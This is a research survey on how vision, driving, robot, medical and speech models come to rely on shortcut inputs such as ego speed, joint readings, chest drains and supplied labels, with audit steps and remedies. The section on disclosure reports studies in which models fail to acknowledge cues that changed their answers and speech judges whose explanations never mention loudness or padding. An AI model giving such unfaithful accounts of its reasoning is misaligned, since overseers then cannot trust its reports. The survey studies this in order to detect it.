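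Ego-MLP is a small network trained without camera images. Its only inputs are the motion data and a command such as "turn left". The table compares it with two well-known planners, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed.

| Planner | Input | Average distance from human path (m) | Planned paths that hit a kerb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 | 1.93 |
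| UniAD | Cameras and motion data | 0.46 | 1.59 |
| VAD | Cameras | 1.25 | 3.82 |
| VAD | Cameras and motion data | 0.37 | 2.47 |
| Ego-MLP | Motion data | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| Straight ahead | Motion data | 0.83 | 8.62 |

The network without cameras does best on distance, and even the straight-ahead rule beats both camera-only planners. The main reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where the current speed almost determines the path. Li and colleagues introduced the kerb measure because the usual scores hardly penalise a path that leaves the road.

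Better perception can also worsen a planner's benchmark score. When the researchers trained their own simple planner to recognise the road layout as well, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Turns make up only about 13% of the test scenes, so the average collision rate rose. A developer who relied on that average would have dropped a component that prevented about two thirds of the collisions on turns.

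Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank camera images. VAD could no longer detect any objects, yet its average distance from the human path increased only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. The cameras did make some difference, since the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and the share of paths that hit a kerb rose from 2.47% to 3.71%.

False speed readings had a far larger effect, and VAD's plans followed them almost completely. This part of the experiment is close to a wrong-label test. When the reported speed was zero, VAD planned to stay almost still, and its error was 6.16 metres. If VAD only multiplied the reported speed by time, reporting half the true speed should give half that error, or 3.08 metres. The actual error was 3.19 metres, and it was 3.20 metres when the reported speed was one and a half times the true speed.

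The version of VAD without motion data was off by only 1.25 metres, so the images contained enough information to plan a much better path than the one VAD planned from the false speed. But that version was trained separately, and VAD may never have learned to extract this information once it had the speed. Li and colleagues suspect that this happened in their own planner. Adding motion data shifted the focus of the planner's internal image features from the area ahead of the car to the car's immediate surroundings, often behind it.

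They also simulated snow, fog, glare and rain, which raised VAD's error to between 0.44 and 0.45 metres. The reported speed was correct in those runs. They would have needed to supply a false speed in both clear and foggy conditions to test whether reliance on the reported speed depends on visibility.

### Joint positions in place of the camera image

Robot policies, the networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements, often also receive readings of the robot's own position, such as its joint angles, where its gripper is and how far the gripper is open. These readings are usually accurate, but they don't show where objects are.

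In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the robot model π0 to put a pen into a holder, using demonstrations in which the table was always 80 cm high. A policy trained with proprioceptive readings succeeded in all 30 trials at that height, but in none of the 30 trials at 72 cm and none of the 30 at 90 cm. A policy trained without the readings succeeded in all 30 trials at 80 cm, all 30 at 72 cm and 17 of 30 at 90 cm. With wider-angle cameras on the robot's wrist, the policy without readings succeeded in 29 of 30 trials at 90 cm.

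In training, a given gripper height had always called for the same next movement. At the new table heights, the readings were still correct, but the same reading now called for a different movement. When the experimenters shifted the reported height by the change in table height, the policy with readings succeeded in every trial at both new heights, so its cameras showed enough for the task. Demonstrations at table heights from 75 to 84 cm raised success at 72 and 90 cm only to 11.7%.

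Removing the readings worked only because the policy output movements relative to the gripper's current position and orientation. When the policy output movements in other forms, it failed at every new height even without the readings.

Studies disagree about how much a robot's performance depends on these readings. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the policy by Zhao, Lu and colleagues succeeded 93.8% of the time with readings and 94.5% without. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, removing the readings cut success from 99.6% to 18.2% on tasks with different objects and from 85.2% to 2.0% on long tasks. When the experimenters restarted failed runs just before the grasp, the policy with readings completed 94.4% of them, and the one without completed 5.6%. The two studies used different policies, so the effect of removing the readings probably depends on how the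 policy works.

In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a real robot's readings conflict with its cameras by closing its gripper too early. The readings resembled a successful grasp, although the cup was still on the table. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot continued to the destination without the cup. When they set the readings to zero, it continued without the cup in 17 trials and went back for it in the other 33. But zeroing the readings also lowered success on the normal task from 70% to 40%.

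Part of that loss may come from replacing the readings with zeros without retraining the policy, which had learned to work with readings and had not seen zeros in training. Zhao, Lu and colleagues retrained theirs. The 17 trials also show that the readings were not the only cause. A closed gripper is visible in the images too, and the policy may have learned that a closed gripper usually holds something.

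*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* by Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) offers an explanation of how the reliance develops. Adding proprioceptive readings to a camera-only policy lowered the success rate on all eight simulated tasks, from an average of 73% to 63%. In an assembly task, the experimenters let the camera-only policy control the robot and switched to the policy with readings for ten steps at a time. The switch made little difference while the robot was moving steadily, but it noticeably hurt performance when the robot had to locate a part or fit parts together.

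At such moments the image changes only slightly from one frame to the next, while the readings change clearly. Training can therefore reduce error faster by using the readings, so the policy learns less from the images. This resembles the greedy learning that Wu and colleagues found in networks with two inputs. When Lu and colleagues weakened the training updates for the readings at these moments, the policies overtook the camera-only ones on all eight tasks, which supports their explanation.

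This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that reliance depends on how hard perception is, but the handover test measures harm rather than reliance. An object's location appears only in the image, so ignoring the image equally at all times would still do the most harm when the policy had to find something. The images were also not too hard to learn from, since the camera-only policy succeeded in 92% of trials on a pick-and-place task, compared with 78% for the policy with readings.

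A robot's posture can affect which hand it uses. In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) trained a humanoid robot to pick up an apple on its left or right. From one starting pose, it repeatedly favoured its right hand even when the apple was on the left. They traced this preference to two joints in the right arm by swapping joint values between poses. Adding demonstrations near a pose where the robot had done poorly raised success there from 30% to 75%. The cameras also show the robot's arms, so the experiment doesn't establish that the joint readings alone caused the preference.

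Proprioceptive readings did not reduce task success in the most controlled comparison, *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026). The study kept the model, training data and test procedure fixed and varied only how the readings entered the model. Across 45 simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate was 54.6% without readings and between 55.7% and 57.7% with them, and only the largest gain was statistically clear.

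Past readings also helped, unlike in the driving experiments. On longer tasks, feeding the last eight readings directly into the part of the model that generates movements raised success from 28.2% to 39.0%. Repeating the current reading eight times gave only 30.8%, so most of the gain came from the earlier readings. Much longer histories lowered success, especially on precise tasks with knobs and switches.

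The tests on the longer tasks used new episodes of tasks the robot had trained on. A policy that had only memorised which movement follows which reading could do well on these tests and still fail at a new table height.

### Chest drains and hospital signatures

A chest X-ray classifier should recognise signs of disease, but the image also contains clues about where it was taken and how doctors treated the patient. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from, and in 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 classifiers relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as text markers.

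Widely used chest X-ray datasets still contain clues to an image's source. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network trained to tell which of four public datasets an X-ray came from was right almost every time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows only that the source is easy to recognise, and a disease classifier might not use it.

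A classifier can score better by identifying the hospital whenever a disease is more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose a dataset has the same number of X-rays from each of two hospitals, and pneumonia affects 30% of the patients at one and 5% at the other. A classifier that recognises only the hospital, and rates every patient at the one with more pneumonia as more likely to be ill, would get an AUC of 0.72 on the combined data. Within either hospital its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance, so it would not help the doctors there.

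The best-documented clue from treatment is the chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose pneumothorax classifier had an AUC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same pattern on two datasets.

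A drain appears after a doctor has diagnosed the collapsed lung, just as a brake light comes on after the driver has decided to brake. The classifier is therefore less accurate on patients who still need a diagnosis than on those who already have one. The drain may not explain the whole gap, since treated and untreated cases can also differ in how visible the collapse is. Adding a drain to an image or erasing one would test the drain's effect more directly.

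### Compression and camera traces in ordinary photos

An image encoder, the part of a vision system that turns a picture into numbers, should represent what the picture shows. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied why encoders also pick up how a picture was made, including its JPEG compression, resizing and camera model. These settings leave slight traces in the pixels that people rarely notice, and they correlate with content. For example, photos of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land.

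One experiment measured whether compression interferes with recognition by classifying test pictures according to the most similar labelled pictures. In the first condition, the labelled pictures of the correct category had the same compression settings as the test picture, and all the others had different settings. The second condition reversed this. An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both, so the difference in accuracy measures an encoder's sensitivity to compression.

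They then controlled the correlation between compression settings and image category themselves. They defined 22 combinations of settings and assigned one to each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. A chosen share of each category's pictures got its assigned settings, and the rest got random ones. The larger this share, the more sensitive the trained encoder became to the settings. With no correlation, a simple classifier could hardly recover the settings from the encoder's output.

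Strong correlations also reduced accuracy on ordinary test photos but raised it on photos compressed in the same pattern as the training data. Weak correlations caused no noticeable loss on ordinary photos. When every picture was compressed with its category's settings, the encoder's output grouped pictures by compression and almost completely mixed the two categories that the researchers plotted.

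Natural correlations are much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between compression and category is 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger one. Encoders trained on the larger version were still more sensitive to compression, although small differences in training could have contributed. Similarly, for camera settings in captioned web photos, three training sets had correlations of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, and the last produced the most interference with recognition.

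An encoder trained on the artificial compression data also revealed more about resizing, camera make and aperture, which Stojnić and colleagues had not linked to the categories. They then added one layer to several finished encoders and trained it to hide only the compression settings. This also reduced sensitivity to other traces, and recognition accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. They conclude that encoders come to rely on fine pixel detail in general, rather than on one particular artefact.

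Training with blurred, recoloured and greyscale pictures also reduced sensitivity and raised one encoder's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. The added layer was less consistent on unusual images such as sketches. It helped the most sensitive encoders most and sometimes made less sensitive ones worse.

A compression trace in the pixels is separate from the EXIF field that records the same setting, so changing the field or deleting all the metadata leaves the trace unchanged. Like position in the stars-and-moons pictures, the trace affects the model's answer only through a learned correlation.

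### How the cases compare with a specialist's label

These systems learned during training to rely on the extra input. Similar systems often used the harder evidence successfully without an easier input, as in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. None of these experiments varied the difficulty of perception while the extra input was false, so they don't test the capability-dependent rule.

| Extra input | Valid evidence? | Source of the reliance | Shown to depend on how hard perception is? |
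|---|---|---|---|
| Brake light or previous action | Only while an expert is in control | Training | No |
| Car's own speed | Yes, but not about the road or traffic | Training | No |
| Robot's joint positions | Yes, but not about where objects are | Training | Suggested, but not shown |
| Chest drain | Yes, but only after a diagnosis | Training | No |
| Hospital signature | Only about how common a disease is there | Training | No |
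| Compression and camera traces | Only while the correlation lasts | Training | No |
| Specialist's label | Usually | The label in the prompt, together with a learned readiness to accept text | Partly, with clear exceptions |

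## How to detect the reliance and reduce it

A developer who adds a specialist's label to a prompt needs to know how often the model will repeat a wrong label and how much accuracy the model would lose without the label. Ordinary test scores measure neither, so an auditor has to change the label and keep everything else the same.

### Steps of an audit

The auditor needs items with known answers, and runs the model on each of them under several conditions.

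1. Measure unaided accuracy with the same question and answer options as in the rest of the audit. A figure from a different task can mislead, as Gemini-3-Flash's much better results on pairs of clips show. The prompt should keep its usual layout with the label field empty, in case the rest of the text affects how well the model uses the recording.

2. Supply a true label, a false label and no label on the same items. Unrelated text is a useful fourth condition, because it shows whether extra text disrupts the answer whatever its content. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested six vision-language models in all four conditions. On pictures of odd scenes, a correct description lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 26.3% to 17.8%, so an auditor can't assume that true text helps.

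3. Remove other routes to the answer, such as a transcript in a test of which language someone is speaking. A transcript can also distort judgments of quality. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, had a speech judge compare a concise and a wordier version of the same statement. It preferred the wordier clip at a rate of 0.71 or 0.26, depending on which version's transcript it received.

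4. Report unusable answers separately. Counting them as errors could make a model such as Voxtral look deaf to language, and dropping them could leave a small and unusual sample.

5. Vary the wording and place of the label. Lai and Huang first had a Gemini model write the false descriptions, and GPT-5.1 answered 7.9% of the questions correctly. With false descriptions by GPT-4o, on 100 of the pictures, it answered 68.0% correctly. If the model compares two clips, the auditor should also run both orders. One of Huo's judges chose the second clip in 91.6% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

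6. Repeat the test on an attribute that the model handles well. Without this step, an auditor who finds copying on emotion can't tell whether it is limited to weak attributes. For Qwen2-Audio, it was not.

### Margins of error and the share of false labels

The 95% margin of error for a follow rate F measured on n independent items is roughly 1.96 × √(F(1 − F)/n). A rate of 0.10 on 240 items has a margin of about 0.04, so the true rate probably lies between 0.06 and 0.14. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Even if a model never repeats a false label on 240 items, its true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

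These figures are optimistic for the RAVDESS clips, because only 24 actors recorded them. If a judge copies more often for some voices than for others, the clips are not independent and the real margin is wider. Resampling whole actors instead of single clips would measure how much wider it is.

The auditor also has to decide how many labels should be false. A test in which every label is false measures susceptibility, meaning how far a wrong label can move the model. It doesn't measure the harm to expect in use, where most labels are right. Expected accuracy in use is

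accuracy = q × (accuracy with true labels) + (1 − q) × (accuracy with false labels)

where q is the specialist's accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash was right on 10% of clips with a false emotion label. If it always adopts true labels, then with a specialist that is right 80% of the time it will be right on 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 82% of clips. Its unaided accuracy was 47%. The same label thus costs Gemini 37 points in the wrong-label test and gains it 35 points in use. On these assumptions, the label helps as long as the specialist is right more than 41% of the time.

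This estimate treats the specialist's mistakes as random. Real classifiers probably err most on ambiguous clips, where the judge is likely to be weak too. To measure expected harm, an auditor should supply the classifier's actual outputs on recordings from the intended use. But if the classifier is 80% accurate, only 48 of 240 clips will have wrong labels, and the margin of error on a follow rate of 0.10 grows to more than 0.08, so it is better to run both tests than to rely on either one.

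### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

An auditor can only change a label or field they already suspect. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes counterfactual modality attribution, a way to look for other cues when a model classifies an image together with a text.

The method first searches for small edits to the image and text that change the classifier's prediction. One generative model proposes the image edits and another proposes the text edits. The classifier's scores guide the search, which doesn't require access to the classifier's weights.

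It then tries the original and altered inputs in all four combinations. For each one it records v, the log-odds of the original prediction, and calculates three contributions:

- Image: v(original image, altered text) − v(both altered)
- Text: v(altered image, original text) − v(both altered)
- Interaction: v(both original) − v(original image, altered text) − v(altered image, original text) + v(both altered)

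Suppose v is 3.0 with both originals, 1.5 with only the original image, −1.5 with only the original text, and −2.0 with neither. The image then contributes 3.5, the text 0.5 and the interaction 1.0, or 70%, 10% and 20% of the total.

The method compares each case with a reference set and flags those whose contributions are unusual for that model. It doesn't flag a case just because the image contributes a lot, since the image may hold the relevant evidence. For each flagged case, a reviewer can look at the edits to see which part of the input changed the prediction.

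Hasić and colleagues planted shortcuts in two datasets to test this. In one, handwritten digits came with short text records. A small mark in the corner revealed the class in 2% of inputs, and a line of text did so in another 2%. The other dataset contained radiology images and reports, and a hospital marker on 6% of the images indicated "abnormal". The method separated predictions that followed a shortcut from clean ones with an AUC of 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the radiology images.

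At the main threshold, the method flagged every case with a planted image cue, 73.8% of those with the text cue, and no clean case. The perfect results are fragile because each group had at most 15 digit inputs or 10 radiology inputs. An existing method, InterSHAP, detected the shortcuts almost equally well (0.985 and 1.000).

The new method's advantage is in locating the cue. The regions it edited overlapped the image markers by 0.97 and 0.84, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best of the other methods that could locate cues reached 0.56 and 0.15.

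The method is less suited to a specialist's label that appears in every prompt, because it flags only unusual behavior and heavy reliance on the label would be normal for that model. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss common shortcuts. It also takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor. If the suspect field is known, changing it directly takes less computation and gives a clearer answer.

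### Whether the model discloses the reliance

Asking the model what it relied on, or reading the explanation it gives with its answer, would be easier still but may miss the reliance. Earlier studies, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), found that language models can fail to acknowledge cues that changed their answers, as Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) note in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*.

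Javadov and colleagues tested whether ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could describe their own dependence on an input. In one task, a model received either a film's plot summary or its poster and named the film's genres. It also predicted what it would answer if it had both. The experimenters then supplied both and compared the model's answer with its prediction.

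The missing input changed the answer in 70.1% of cases for the median combination of model and input, but the models had predicted a change in only 9.6%. Across all four tasks, actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and available input. In the other two, the answers never changed.

Part of the gap comes from the method. The prompt included a remark that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed it for two of the models, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. They also counted any difference in the list of genres as a change, but with a looser criterion the median rate of actual change was still 62.9%.

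The models' warnings were more accurate than their reassurances. When a model stated that the plot or the poster alone was not enough, the other input changed its answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. But the models gave this warning in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer later changed. An auditor can therefore give some weight to a warning, but very little to the absence of one.

On a small set of driving questions, the models' statements were better than this suggests. The experimenters divided six camera views into two groups, only one of which contained the evidence. When a model's statement named a single group as the basis for its answer, that group contained the evidence 97.3% of the time. A model may identify the relevant evidence well even if its statements are wrong about how much its answer depends on each input.

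Explanations from speech judges are even less informative. Huo and colleagues changed one property of a clip at a time, such as its loudness, and asked six judges to rate speech quality. All five judges that could compare two clips preferred the louder one, at an average rate of 0.578 (0.5 means no preference), even though the speech was the same. Human listeners also preferred the louder clip, at a rate of 0.612.

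A search of the explanations given by one judge, UniSRM, found no uses of "loud", "loudness" or "volume", and terms such as "level" or "decibel" appeared in under 1% of them. This is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems, because loudness changed only a minority of UniSRM's verdicts, and in most comparisons an accurate explanation would not need to mention it.

When the experimenters added a second of silence to each end of a clip, UniSRM almost always preferred the unpadded version, and the padded clip's preference rate fell to 0.069. Its explanations never mentioned silence or duration, and only 1.25% contained a word such as "padding" or "trailing". All of them used general terms such as "prosody", "naturalness" or "quality". The judge may have detected the silence internally, but a developer could not have learned this from the explanations.

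Judges mentioned repeated speech more often, in 5.7% to 27.9% of explanations, but these mentions predicted the verdict poorly. The judge SpeechJudge-GRM rejected the clip with repeated speech in 78.5% of the cases where it mentioned the repetition and in 59.7% where it didn't.

Neither study used a classifier's label as a cue. To measure disclosure for a label, an auditor could take the trials in which a false label changed a correct answer and count how many explanations attribute the answer to the label. The count should exclude explanations that mention the label but cite the voice as confirming it.

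### The price of resisting false labels

A remedy can lower the follow rate by making the model ignore the specialist. False labels then no longer mislead the model, but it also loses the benefit of correct ones.

To raise accuracy, a remedy has to make the judge reject false labels without also rejecting too many true ones. For a judge that is right 47% of the time and a specialist that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, false labels on clips the judge can identify by itself make up 0.20 × 0.47 = 9.4% of all clips. True labels on clips it would get wrong make up 0.80 × 0.53 = 42.4%. If the judge starts out copying every label, a remedy raises accuracy only if the judge then rejects the first group of labels at more than 4.5 times the rate of the second. An audit of a remedy should therefore report how often the model still adopts true labels, as well as the follow rate.

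This drawback matters less if the judge is meant to check the specialist, since withholding the specialist's label is the simplest way to keep the judge's verdict independent.

### Leaving the label out

A designer can omit any field that predicts the requested answer and keep the rest of the prompt. The effect on results depends on how good the specialist is on the recordings being analysed. Removing the emotion scores from TRACE, for example, hurt results on one dataset and apparently helped on the other. A designer can also leave out specialist outputs case by case, as ToolGate does by blocking tool calls that seem unlikely to help.

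If the specialist label is removed, the model may rely on another cue instead. In the speech audit, GPT-Audio gave the false emotion almost as often with only a false reference answer as with a false specialist label. Removing the label but leaving the reference in place would have barely reduced these errors.

The same problem arises when developers train a model to avoid a shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, matched the type of car 95% of the time. They measured how far accuracy dropped when one or both of these cues matched the wrong type.

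One remedy, SUBG, resamples the training pictures to break the correlation, but it can do this only for cues that someone has labelled.

| Training method | Accuracy on usual pictures (%) | Drop, wrong background (points) | Drop, wrong object (points) | Drop, both wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| SUBG, object labelled | 93.1 | 60.2 | none | 62.4 |
| SUBG, background labelled | 92.6 | none | 36.4 | 35.8 |
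| SUBG, both labelled | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Removing the network's reliance on the object made it rely about four times as much on the background. With labels for both cues, SUBG relied less on both, but its accuracy on the usual pictures fell by more than 26 points. Resampling probably left it with too little data, since both cues were wrong in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

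Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, mostly avoided this problem. It trains several final layers on the same image features, each using pictures altered to disrupt a different cue. Another small classifier estimates which kind of altered picture a new one resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. The developer has to know which cues to disrupt but doesn't have to label them in each picture.

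These networks learned their shortcuts in training, so deleting a field from a prompt may not have the same effect. Still, after removing a label, an auditor should repeat the whole test, making each remaining cue false in turn.

### Asking for an answer before showing the label

A designer can withhold the label only until the model has committed to its own reading. Lai and Huang tested this approach with a procedure they call System-2 Visual Arbitration (S2VA).

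S2VA uses two calls to the same model. In the first, the model receives the picture and the question and writes a report of what the picture shows, with a confidence between 0 and 1. In the second, it receives the question, the report and the outside text, but not the picture. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should prefer its report if the report conflicts with the text and its confidence was above 0.7. It may rely on the text or on general knowledge if its confidence was below 0.4 or if it reported that the relevant detail wasn't visible. Otherwise it should weigh the evidence, favoring the report. No software enforces these thresholds.

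The table shows accuracy on pictures of odd scenes with false text. The middle version also uses two calls, but the model sees the text in both. The last two columns come from the 100 pictures for which GPT-4o rewrote the false text.

| Model | One call (%) | Two calls, text in both (%) | S2VA (%) | Rewritten text, one call (%) | Rewritten text, S2VA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 84.2 | 68.0 | 85.0 |
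| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7 | 75.6 | 80.0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 | 88.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 84.0 | 68.0 |

S2VA helped five of the six models tested with the original false text, but three of the four tested with the rewritten text did better with a single call. Withholding the text from the first call accounts for only part of the improvement. It added 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and between 3 and 9 for four other models, but lowered Kimi K2.5's score by about 5. Most of GPT-5.1's gain came from the two-step procedure and its instructions. A simpler two-call version without the instruction to prefer visual evidence reached only 11.8%.

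The wording of the questions makes these gains hard to interpret. One question asks which food people usually heat in a microwave, and the picture shows ice cream inside one. Lai and Huang count "ice cream" as correct, although "leftovers" is a sensible answer to the question as written. Even with no outside text, the six models scored only 8.6% to 56.3% on these pictures. S2VA may have helped partly by making clear that the picture should decide the answer.

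Results on ordinary pictures are better evidence that GPT-5.1 followed false text. The usual answer in these pictures is also the visible one, but false text still lowered the model's accuracy from 64.0% to 39.1%.

With true text, S2VA scored higher than the single call for all six models, so that comparison didn't show the expected loss. But under S2VA, five of the six models were less accurate with true text than with false text. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 79.4% with true text and 84.2% with false text. If the procedure had used correct information well, scores should have been higher with true text.

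Confidence thresholds are also a weak safeguard. Lai and Huang simulated a rule that used Claude Sonnet 4.5's S2VA answer only if its stated confidence reached a cut-off, and its single-call answer otherwise. Accuracy barely changed for any cut-off up to 0.85, because nearly all confidence scores were high. Under such a rule, a speech judge that reports equally high confidence in its emotion readings would overrule an 80% accurate classifier in almost every conflict, although its own readings are right less than half the time.

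The first call alone can help check a specialist. Software can store the model's answer from that call, compare it with the specialist's label and send disagreements to a person. The full two-call procedure took about 1.5 times as long as a single call in Lai and Huang's tests.

### Stating how reliable the specialist is

A prompt can also state the specialist's accuracy, which takes almost no effort. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 adjusted in the right direction when given the accuracy, but it still deferred too often.

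General warnings can greatly improve accuracy. When Lai and Huang warned GPT-5.1 that the text might be fabricated, its accuracy with false text rose from 7.9% to 48.5%. A strong instruction to discard conflicting text raised it to 57.3%. Asking the model to list the evidence from the picture and from the text separately before answering raised it to 73.5%, the highest of any single-call prompt.

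A warning of this kind does not state how reliable the classifier is, and it would be false for one that is right 80% of the time. A model that followed it literally would discard four correct labels for every wrong one. Describing where the classifier fails, for example on calm voices, would be more useful because the model could then discount the label "neutral" while still relying on "angry". None of the experiments on stated accuracy or warnings tried this.

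### Training the model to use both sources

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, tried to correct the imbalance through training. They first measured how often models pointed out a contradiction between two pieces of evidence. Models noticed up to 90% of contradictions between two texts or two images, but as few as 3% when the evidence was split between different kinds of input. Weakness with images can't explain the gap, since the same models detected contradictions between two images about as well as between two texts.

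They traced the difference to attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. In the model they examined, text contributed more than images. Increasing attention to the image raised the detection of conflicts between text and image by 18 points. Banerjee and colleagues' attention-knockout experiments complement this result by weakening the text's influence instead.

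Their training method asks the model to complete a text task and an unrelated image task in the same example, with no conflict between the inputs. Ordinary training on a mixture of separate text and image examples hardly helped, presumably because the two kinds of input never competed for attention within an example. Combining the tasks roughly doubled Qwen2.5-VL's detection of conflicts between text and image. Accuracy also rose by 1.2 to 4.4 points on four tests of visual reasoning.

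The trained model is better at noticing a conflict, but a model can notice one and still side with the wrong source. Wu and colleagues didn't measure a follow rate or check whether the trained model still made good use of correct text. Noticing is still valuable by itself for a speech judge, because a flagged disagreement can go to a person.

Training directly on conflicting labels is another option, but what the model learns would depend on the share of labels that are false. If every label is false, the model can learn never to give the supplied label, even when that label is right. If the labels are random, it learns to ignore them. If they are false only as often as a real specialist's, training still rewards copying the label wherever the specialist is more accurate than the model's own perception.
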